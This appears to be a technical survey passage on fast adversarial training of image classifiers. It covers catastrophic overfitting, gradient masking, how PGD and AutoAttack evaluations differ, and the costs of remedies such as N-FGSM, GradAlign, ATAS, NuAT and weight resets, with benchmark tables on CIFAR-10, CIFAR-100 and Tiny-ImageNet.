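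More steps do not necessarily help. With steps of 0.25, PGD moves from the clean input to −0.25, where the slope is positive, then back to 0, and repeats these two moves forever. Starting from a different point helps because the slope is +0.08 at a distance of 0.1 on either side of the clean input, and one full step to the right from either point produces an error.

Gradients can also mislead an attack by nearly vanishing. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Its input gradient is

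sum over the wrong classes i of pᵢ·(gradient of zᵢ − gradient of z_y)

where z stands for the network's class scores, p for the resulting probabilities and y for the correct class. When the network is almost certain, every pᵢ in this sum is tiny. If the correct class leads its only rival by 20, for example, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. FGSM and FGM ignore the gradient's size, so a small gradient does no harm by itself. The attack fails when rounding errors distort the gradient's direction or turn its entries into exact zeros.

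### From label leaking to the random-step attack

The first sign of masking in one-step training was the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016. Their FGSM-trained ImageNet network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but between 86% and 89% of FGSM images. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified an adversarial image made with the correct label but misclassified one made without it. They also went back to the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, too few for anyone to have noticed. They advised against testing with one-step attacks that use the correct label, and recommended using the network's most likely label instead.

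This advice is not enough if label leaking has another cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct labels. It also reports that the gradients at the clean and perturbed images were slightly negatively correlated at some small radii. A step along the clean image's gradient can then lower the loss, as on the curve above, making the attacked image easier to classify.

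Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues gave the general explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The training loss on one-step perturbations can be low because no allowed perturbation has a high loss, or because the one-step attack fails to find those that do. A sufficiently flexible network can reach either outcome with the same training loss. They compared the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way the designer did not intend.

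To find out which solution training had reached, they examined the one-step ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. On an ordinary network of the same design, the one-step attack produced on average 19% of the loss of an iterative attack. On the adversarially trained network it produced only 7%, and the average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, at 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so they had not vanished but pointed in unhelpful directions.

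If the gradient is unreliable only close to the image, an attacker can take a random step away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' random start does this, splitting the radius equally between the random step and the gradient step. At a radius of 16/256, the results on 10,000 test images were as follows.

| Attack on the one-step network | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
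| None | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 26.6% |
| One gradient step computed on another network | up to 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The random step strengthened the attack more than a first gradient step did, so the gradient at the clean image was a worse attack direction than a random one. The transferred perturbations also suggest that the one-step network's gradients misdirected the attack. An attack normally works best when it uses the target's own gradients. The ordinary network misclassified 69.6% of images under its own one-step attack and at most 43.8% under perturbations from other ordinary networks. The one-step network instead misclassified more images under transferred perturbations than under its own one-step attack.

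Perturbations computed on the one-step network were also weaker against other networks. An ordinary Inception v4 network had an error of 31.1% on them, compared with 39.2% on perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. This is good evidence that training weakened the attack itself and did not merely teach the network to resist it.

Tramèr and colleagues then trained on perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not distort. The worst error under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, but the network remained about as vulnerable to the random-step attack computed from its own gradients. An MNIST network trained on the random-step attack was over 90% accurate under that attack but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD. A network can therefore do well against transferred perturbations, or against the attack it trained on, and still be vulnerable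 to other attacks.

### Masking with and without collapse

Catastrophic overfitting ends in gradient masking. Pan followed a collapsing network with two versions of PGD at a radius of 8/255. The network's accuracy rose to 86% under three steps of 2/255 but collapsed under ten steps, so anyone monitoring the run with only the short attack would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement. This is partly because three such steps from the clean image can move a value by at most 6/255, which never reaches the edge of the cube. Pan also points to saturated scores. A network can widen the lead of the correct class without changing any prediction, which flattens the loss so much that short attacks stall while longer ones still reach the decision boundary.

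A long attack can fail too. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran one of their experiments with added class patterns on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. After the collapse, even 50-step PGD seemed to fail, so they measured robustness with AutoAttack. On their other datasets, they ran AutoAttack at the two ends of each curve, and its results agreed with PGD's. The same kind of training thus produced masking that PGD could overcome in some cases but not in others.

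Gradient masking can occur without a collapse, and even without adversarial training. Lee and Chandrakasan studied networks with ordinary training and found three causes: a loss close to zero, kinks in the network's activation and pooling functions, and attacks with too few steps. Near-zero loss alone greatly inflated the measured accuracy. A small CIFAR-10 network seemed to have 28.7% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255, but only 9.9% when they also attacked the images it still classified correctly, using a loss aimed at the second most likely class. The same change reduced its PGD accuracy from 6.3% to 0.1%. Kinks mattered mainly for single-step attacks. On SVHN, using smooth substitutes for these functions in the gradient computation reduced a wide residual network's FGSM accuracy from 49.7% to 39.7%, but its PGD accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

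One-step training can therefore mask a network's gradients completely, partly or not at all, and a test with only one kind of attack may not show how much they are masked.

### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

Two common reasons for PGD to fail are a badly chosen step size and the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, changed both and added two attacks that work differently. The result is AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

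**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and keeps some momentum from the previous move. At preset iterations, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. On the rippled curve above, where PGD with steps of 0.25 got stuck, Auto-PGD moves from 0 to −1, then to 0.25 and then to 1, where the network is wrong.

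**Auto-PGD with a different loss.** The second attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio ("logits" are the class scores):

DLR = −(z_y − highest score among the wrong classes) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 10, 8 and 5 with the first class correct, the DLR is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 changes neither its predictions nor the DLR, but the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero in practice because the wrong classes' probabilities vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

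The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, from Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It uses the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores to approximate the boundary between them by a flat surface, then moves to this surface while staying as close as it can to the original image. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and searches again. It has no step size, and rescaling the scores doesn't affect it.

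The last attack, **Square Attack**, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that masking does not affect it because it uses no gradients. Random search is usually less efficient than a good gradient attack, so its successes are most informative on images where the gradient attacks failed.

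The choice of attack can greatly change a defence's measured robustness. Croce and Hein tested a published defence, a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, using PGD at ε = 8/255, and it kept 90.2% accuracy with steps of either ε/10 or ε/2. When they divided the network's scores by a million, which changes no prediction, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with the shorter steps and 2.5% with the longer ones. The FAB attack reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling the scores.

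Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, and for all but two they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 networks the difference was over 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It remains the main measure in robustness benchmarks, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

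### Reading the gap between PGD and AutoAttack

AutoAttack should give a lower robust accuracy than PGD even for a network without gradient masking, because it is a stronger attack. The gap suggests masking when it is large compared with the gaps for similar networks.

In Mehouachi and Jabari's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, the gap is 8.9 points for their adaptive Lp method and 7.9 points for N-FGSM, the one-step method from *Make Some Noise*. N-FGSM uses stronger noise than random-start FGSM and omits the clipping. Taken at face value, these gaps suggest that PGD overstates the robustness of both methods by a similar amount, but the adaptive method's lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.8, which is little more than the variation between seeds.

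However, these gaps may not be real, because a gap is meaningful only if both attacks target the same network, and the PGD and AutoAttack figures seem to come from different networks. The results for random-start FGSM are incompatible, at 0.00% under PGD and 35.77% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM's clean accuracy also differs, at 81.64% in the PGD results and 74.73% in the AutoAttack results.

The benchmark of Pan and Yao meets this condition. The table gives averages over three seeds at 8/255. Some are from the benchmark, and the others are from runs that Mehouachi and Jabari added under its protocol.

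| Training method | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% | 2.0 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
| Plain FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 5.2 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.3 |
| Adaptive Lp | 51.97% | 46.77% | 5.2 |
| Adaptive Lp, noisy start and output penalty | 56.12% | 49.62% | 6.5 |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 |

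The gaps for one-step methods are mostly a few points wider than those for multi-step methods, which is consistent with mild masking. The adaptive method's gap is no wider than that of plain FGSM or N-FGSM, so nothing here suggests that its robustness comes from masking. But small differences in the gap can still change a ranking. The adaptive method with the two additions scores 2 points higher than multi-step training with averaged weights under PGD, but about 1 point lower under AutoAttack.

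The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy for the method of Kim and colleagues is a warning sign of gradient masking. Their method corrects weak points along the FGSM direction, which prevents a collapse in PGD accuracy, but many weak points seem to remain in other directions. To confirm masking, one would check which of AutoAttack's attacks broke the images that PGD did not. If Square Attack or perturbations from another network succeed where the gradient attacks fail, masked gradients are the cause.

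An average over seeds can also hide a run with gradient masking. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, has an accuracy of 47.19 ± 8.82% under 50-step PGD and 32.46 ± 25.27% under AutoAttack. With three seeds, a spread as wide as the second implies that one run had only about 3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The PGD spread implies that the same run had roughly 37% under PGD, which made a collapsed network look moderately robust.

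### Testing a one-step Euclidean network

A widely used checklist by Carlini and colleagues, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, asks for attacks adapted to the defence, for attacks of different kinds, and for a check that each attack has converged. For a network trained with one Euclidean step, a reasonable procedure would be this:

1. **Try several step sizes.** Croce and Hein compared Euclidean PGD with steps from ε/75 to ε, and ε/4 worked best on average. The best size varies between networks, so it makes sense to test at least one shorter and one longer step, and to add iterations until accuracy stops falling. The 20 steps that Goodwin and colleagues used may or may not be enough.
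2. **Restart from random points.** Ten restarts are a sensible minimum, and an image should count as robust only if it survives all of them. Restarts cannot replace other attacks, though. Over a set of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Euclidean PGD with 100 restarts left an average accuracy of 44.9%, and FAB left 35.6%. In the worst case, PGD's figure was 64.8 points above that of the best attack.
3. **Add attacks that do not depend on the loss gradient.** The Euclidean version of AutoAttack includes FAB and Square Attack, and perturbations from a separately trained network are a useful supplement. For Euclidean networks, Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss made little difference, so a wide gap between PGD and AutoAttack would be more suspicious here than under the L-infinity norm.
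4. **Sweep the radius.** Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at one fixed radius became robust only at that radius, so the sweep should include smaller radii as well as larger ones. Accuracy can never truly rise with the radius, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. It must also fall to zero when the attack has no limit. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read marks on ballots, one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could change every pixel completely, a clear sign of masking. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 27.7 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no network can truly exceed 10% accuracy there. FAB covers the whole sweep in one run.
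5. **Test the final epoch as well as the best one.** In a control experiment by Mehouachi and Jabari, one FGSM run fell from 47% to 16% under ten-step PGD at epoch 37. Its published AutoAttack accuracy of 39.21% comes from epoch 33, so the score alone gives no sign of the collapse. The images used to choose the best epoch should be different from those in the final test.

Goodwin and colleagues relied on PGD alone. Croce and Hein provide some reassurance about the group's Restricted ImageNet results, because they found Euclidean PGD with ten restarts to be the strongest attack on that dataset in 14 of 15 comparisons. Average accuracy was 31.8% under PGD and 33.2% under FAB. But Croce and Hein tested one ordinary network and two with multi-step adversarial training, and gradient masking is a greater risk after single-step training.

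## Remedies and what each costs

Most remedies for catastrophic overfitting change the starting point of the gradient step, the loss, the step length, or the weights. The robust accuracies below are for L-infinity perturbations, with a radius of 8/255 unless another radius is given.

### Stronger noise at the start

N-FGSM avoids the clipping that shortens the gradient step in random-start FGSM. In *Make Some Noise*, the noise counts as a change to the training image, much like a random crop, and the network trains on

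x + η + α·sign(g)

where g is the gradient at x + η and each coordinate of η is uniform between −k and k. The defaults are α = ε and k = 2ε, so a colour value can move by up to 24/255, three times the radius.

The direction of N-FGSM's perturbation is a more likely explanation for its stability than the length. The mean square of a coordinate's change is k²/3 + α², or 7ε²/3 with the defaults, so the perturbation is about 1.53 times as long as plain FGSM's. The distance from the noisy point to the final point is also no shorter than in plain FGSM, so a reduction in length cannot explain the stability. The cosine between the perturbation and the sign vector is 1/1.53 ≈ 0.65, close to the 0.66 at which training with Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's stretched perturbations stayed stable at both 8/255 and 12/255.

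Larger steps need more noise. With a step of 1.25ε, training collapsed with noise of k = 0.5ε but reached 49.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD with k = ε. Training collapsed again when the step was 1.5ε and k = ε. The shape of the noise hardly matters. At the default settings, uniform noise gave 48.1% and Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave 48.3%. The defaults failed in a few harder settings, for example with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, which needed k = 4ε.

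### Perturbations from earlier epochs

Another group of methods starts from what earlier training found. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, describe the simplest version, an earlier method called ATTA. It stores the perturbation of every training image and starts the next epoch's step there:

new δ = clip(old δ + α·sign(g), −ε, ε)

Each image goes through a 30-step PGD attack spread over 30 epochs, while the network changes. The program has to crop and flip each stored perturbation along with its image, and it resets all perturbations every few epochs.

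FGSM-PGI starts its attack from gradient information accumulated during training. According to Pan, it also penalises the distance between the network's outputs for the attacked image and for the starting point.

These methods need extra memory to store a perturbation for each image. At four bytes per value, the perturbations take about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and 4.8 GB for Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels. FGSM-PGI used 1.2 GB more memory than plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 14 GB more on Tiny-ImageNet. For full ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, the perturbations would take about 770 GB, so Huang and colleagues shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels for storage, which reduces this to about 16 GB.

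### Penalising misaligned gradients

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ·[1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))]

The noise η is uniform in the allowed cube, so the cosine is the gradient alignment. With λ = 0.2, the value used for 8/255, an alignment of 0.95 adds 0.01 to the loss and an alignment of 0.05 adds 0.19. The penalty ignores the size of the gradients. Two alternatives that depend on gradient size also prevented collapse at 8/255, but at 16/255 they reached only 13.6% and 25.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD, versus 28.9% for GradAlign.

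GradAlign's penalty contains input gradients, so it needs double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than with FGSM. GradAlign also needs more memory, and Huang and colleagues could not fit it on their GPUs when training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

GradAlign's extra training time is hard to justify at 8/255. Two-step PGD training needs three passes per batch, only one more than FGSM, and reached 48.4% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 47.6% for GradAlign. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where two-step training collapsed in some runs and averaged 9.9% accuracy.

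The right λ also varies with the dataset, perturbation size and training schedule, so finding it can take several slow training runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, but 2.5 and 4.0 on SVHN, and they chose these values on the test sets. With a longer training schedule at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, *Make Some Noise* reports that 0.2 failed and 0.632 was necessary.

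The table compares GradAlign with N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack results from *Make Some Noise*.

| Radius | Plain FGSM | N-FGSM | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.99% | 66.06% | 65.65% |
| 6/255 | 54.00% | 53.94% | 53.99% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 44.36% | 44.11% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 30.45% | 28.66% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 19.00% | 18.40% |

N-FGSM does as well as GradAlign in a third of the time. Neither improves on plain FGSM at radii where plain FGSM is stable.

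The collapse radius can differ between research groups, however. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start FGSM collapsed but plain FGSM did not. *Make Some Noise* reports that plain FGSM collapsed at the same radius, while random-start FGSM reached 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%.

### Penalising changes in the output

NuAT penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images across a whole batch. In the form that Pan uses, the penalty is

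(γ/B)·‖Z_clean − Z_attacked‖_*

where B is the batch size and each matrix has one row of class scores per image. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For two images with score differences of (1, 0) and (1, 0), it is √2 ≈ 1.41. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 2, although the total squared difference is the same. The penalty is therefore larger when the attack moves the scores of different images in different directions. (Pan describes it the other way round, as a penalty on concentration in a few directions.)

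NuAT's random start is too weak for large radii. Under 50-step PGD, NuAT's accuracy fell from 50.1% at 8/255 to 17.5% at 12/255 and 3.3% at 16/255. Combining its penalty with N-FGSM's start gave 51.1%, 38.2% and 29.2% at the same radii, 1.5 to 3 points above N-FGSM alone. At 8/255, the combination lowered clean accuracy from 80.6% to 74.6%.

ELLE and GradAlign both aim to make the loss locally linear, but ELLE took about half as long to train in Pan and Yao's benchmark. LIET removes information about the label during training, which fits the finding that collapsed networks use such information.

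### A different step for each image

Huang and colleagues tested whether some training images are more likely than others to cause a collapse. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by the average size of their input gradient during a stable run, then trained new networks on only the small-gradient images or only the large-gradient ones. As they lengthened the FGSM step, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. The experiment changed the training data directly, but images with large gradients may differ in other ways too, such as being harder to classify.

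Their method, ATAS, gives these images shorter steps. For each image it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient norm and sets the step size α from it:

v ← 0.5·v + 0.5·‖g‖₂²

α = γ / (c + √v)

On CIFAR-10, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255. An image with √v near zero gets a step of 16/255, one with √v = 0.01 gets 8/255, and one with √v = 0.03 gets 4/255. The rule reuses the g already computed for the attack, so it needs no extra pass. Like ATTA, ATAS starts from the previous epoch's perturbation, because after a short step from a random start the perturbation would still be mostly noise.

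With an 18-layer network, ATAS reached 45.4% accuracy under AutoAttack after 0.30 hours of training. ATTA reached 42.5% in the same time, and ten-step PGD training reached 46.0% in 1.23 hours. ATTA used a fixed step of 4/255, so longer steps may account for part of ATAS's lead over it. But in another comparison, ATTA collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255, while ATAS stayed stable with an average step of 9.3/255, so varying the step between images seems to help in itself. With a wide residual network, random-start FGSM collapsed, while ATAS reached 48.7%, about 2.5 points below ten-step PGD training, which took five times as long.

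Huang and colleagues also argue that adaptive steps always converge faster than fixed ones. Their proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the input, which is not true of deep networks. Even under that assumption, their bound for adaptive steps is better than their bound for fixed steps only if the root-mean-square gradient norm is more than 1.19 times the average norm, which requires gradient norms that vary widely between images.

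### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy reverses the collapse after it begins. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with their running average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five resets.

The threshold of 8 points leaves little margin on either side. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse it fell by at least 9.6. With a threshold of 10, one run reset an epoch too late, after the average had deteriorated, and ended with 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 8, the same run ended at 50.6%. Resetting at a fixed epoch without a detector gave 50.0%, so the recovery comes from resetting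 to the average, and the detector only determines when to reset.

The reset rule cannot keep plain FGSM training robust, so Pan built a training method whose average stays robust. Its loss combines ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, NuAT's nuclear-norm penalty and a squared penalty on each image's score differences. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs stayed robust, with about 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and two collapsed to 7.5%. With resets, all four runs stayed robust and averaged 50.45%.

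That result is weaker evidence for the reset than it seems. In the four protected runs, the rule triggered on only one random seed. The other seed that had collapsed without protection survived without a reset, so the rule cannot have saved it. When that seed collapsed without protection, validation accuracy stayed high until the end while robustness on test images disappeared, and the rule cannot detect that kind of failure. Pan acknowledges this limitation and calculates that four successes in four runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

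### The methods under equal conditions

The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, which uses the same network, schedule and data for every method. It also includes Pan's later method, tested under the same protocol but with four seeds instead of three. The last column is the extra training time over N-FGSM divided by the points gained under AutoAttack.

| Method | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory | Extra seconds per point |
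|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 | 1.39 GB | – |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 1.39 GB | – |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 1.39 GB | – |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 2.01 GB | 16,700 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 2.50 GB | – |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 2.54 GB | 333 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 GB | 299 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 1.90 GB | 428 |
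| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 ± 0.20% | about 3,780 | – | 690 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 GB | 1,870 |

Replacing plain FGSM with N-FGSM adds 10.5 points of robust accuracy and takes no extra time. The next two points take 300 to 430 seconds each with LIET, FGSM-PGI or NuAT. Replacing LIET with PGD and averaged weights adds another half point of robust accuracy and 1.7 points of clean accuracy, but takes 4,400 more seconds, or about 8,800 seconds per point of robust accuracy. Mehouachi and Jabari's adaptive norm reaches 46.77% under the same protocol, slightly below N-FGSM.

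Small differences in the table mean little. GradAlign's lead over N-FGSM and NuAT's lead over LIET are both within the variation between seeds. Random-start FGSM requires strictly more computation than plain FGSM, yet its measured time is 5% shorter, so timing differences of this size are probably noise too. FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of random-start FGSM designed for smoother convergence, is listed as the fastest method, at 1,824 seconds, and its robust accuracy of 48.64% makes it a serious rival to N-FGSM.

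Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on whether the PGD training uses weight averaging. The single-step methods used it, while the plain PGD network did not and reached only 44.33%. With averaging, PGD training beat every single-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10. Averaging also makes plain FGSM look better, because the averaged weights can stay robust after the current weights have collapsed. The results also call for caution because Pan and Yao helped develop LIET and reimplemented the competing methods.

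The ranking changes on harder datasets. The accuracies below are again under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 16.62% | 14.87% | 8,109 |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 25.37% | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| ELLE | 21.21% | 18.81% | 19,270 |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| LIET | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
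| NuAT | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| Pan's method with resets | 27.15% | 20.47% | – |
| PGD, averaged weights | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 |

NuAT is the best single-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, but it does worse than plain FGSM on both harder datasets. GradAlign takes longer than multi-step PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and is less robust. LIET and FGSM-PGI still perform well, but FGSM-PGI needs 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for LIET.

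NuAT's failure is at least partly due to tuning. Pan's method also failed on both datasets with the nuclear-norm weight that worked on CIFAR-10, scoring 11.2% and 7.8%. Lowering the weight from 4.0 to 1.25 on CIFAR-100 and to 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet produced the scores in the table. No resets occurred in these runs, so the gains come from the loss. Pan compared the candidate weights by their AutoAttack scores, and if Pan used those scores to choose the weights, the 0.25-point lead over PGD on CIFAR-100 is probably slightly overstated.

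### The price of runs that collapse

A single run's training time understates the cost of a method that sometimes collapses. Suppose a full run takes time T, each run collapses independently with probability p, and the trainer notices a collapse after a fraction f of the run and starts again. There are on average p/(1 − p) failed runs before a success, so the expected time is

T·[1 + f·p/(1 − p)]

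A run of Pan's method without resets takes about 3,780 seconds (T) and has a roughly one-half chance of collapsing (p). If the trainer discovers collapses only at the end of a run (f = 1), the expected time is 7,560 seconds, longer than PGD training with averaged weights. If a validation check catches them at epoch 20 of 100, the expected time falls to about 4,540 seconds. If the check misses half of the collapses, as it missed one of Pan's two, the expected time is about 6,050 seconds.

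These figures are rough because two failures in four runs give only a loose estimate of p, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 93%. One of ELLE's three runs apparently collapsed. At that failure rate, its expected time would rise from 2,943 to about 4,400 seconds, and its successful runs would still average only about 47%, no better than N-FGSM.

N-FGSM and LIET show no sign of collapse in the benchmark, but three good runs are still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 63%. At that rate, if every failure were discovered only at the end of training, getting one good run would take about 5,300 seconds on average with N-FGSM, still less than PGD, and about 7,100 with LIET, roughly the same as PGD. *Make Some Noise* also reports that N-FGSM did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any of eight radii, with three seeds each.

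Catching a collapse early takes comparatively little compute. Running ten PGD steps on 1,000 images after each epoch adds about 10% to the number of passes in a single-step run on CIFAR-10.

### Which remedies carry over to the Euclidean norm?

All these methods use the sign step to build their training perturbations, but none of the remedies seems to depend on it in principle. A Euclidean version would step along the gradient itself and rescale the perturbation instead of clipping it. The table lists the other changes needed.

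| Remedy | Change for the Euclidean norm |
|---|---|
| N-FGSM | New noise distribution |
| FGSM-PGI | None to the idea of reusing earlier gradients |
| GradAlign | Noise from the Euclidean ball; same penalty |
| NuAT | New random start; same penalty |
| LIET and ELLE | None to their aims; any random start needs new noise |
| ATAS | New scale for the step size; same rule |
| Weight reset | None to the rule; Euclidean validation attack and a new threshold |

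N-FGSM needs the most care when adapted to the Euclidean norm. Under the infinity norm, its default noise is about 1.15 times as long as its gradient step. Noise drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius 2ε would be almost twice as long as the step, which would lower the cosine between the perturbation and the step from 0.65 to 0.45. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.15ε/√d would keep the original proportion. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1.0, that standard deviation is about 5/255 per colour value.

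ATAS may suit the Euclidean norm even better than the L-infinity norm. Its step-size rule already uses the Euclidean length of the gradient, and Huang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign.

*Make Some Noise* includes a Euclidean test in which training collapsed with plain FGM but not with N-FGSM. The collapse occurred at radii well above those in common use, which agrees with Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' threshold of about 2 on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Huang and colleagues, Pan and Yao and Pan tested their methods only against L-infinity perturbations.

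The usual Euclidean radii are well below that threshold, so most of these remedies may have little collapse to prevent in Euclidean training. NuAT's penalty on output changes, however, helped even when there was no collapse to prevent. At an L-infinity radius of 6/255, adding it to N-FGSM raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 56.6% to 58.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.7% to 78.9%. Such a penalty is therefore the more promising remedy to test for Euclidean training at ordinary radii, if the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable.
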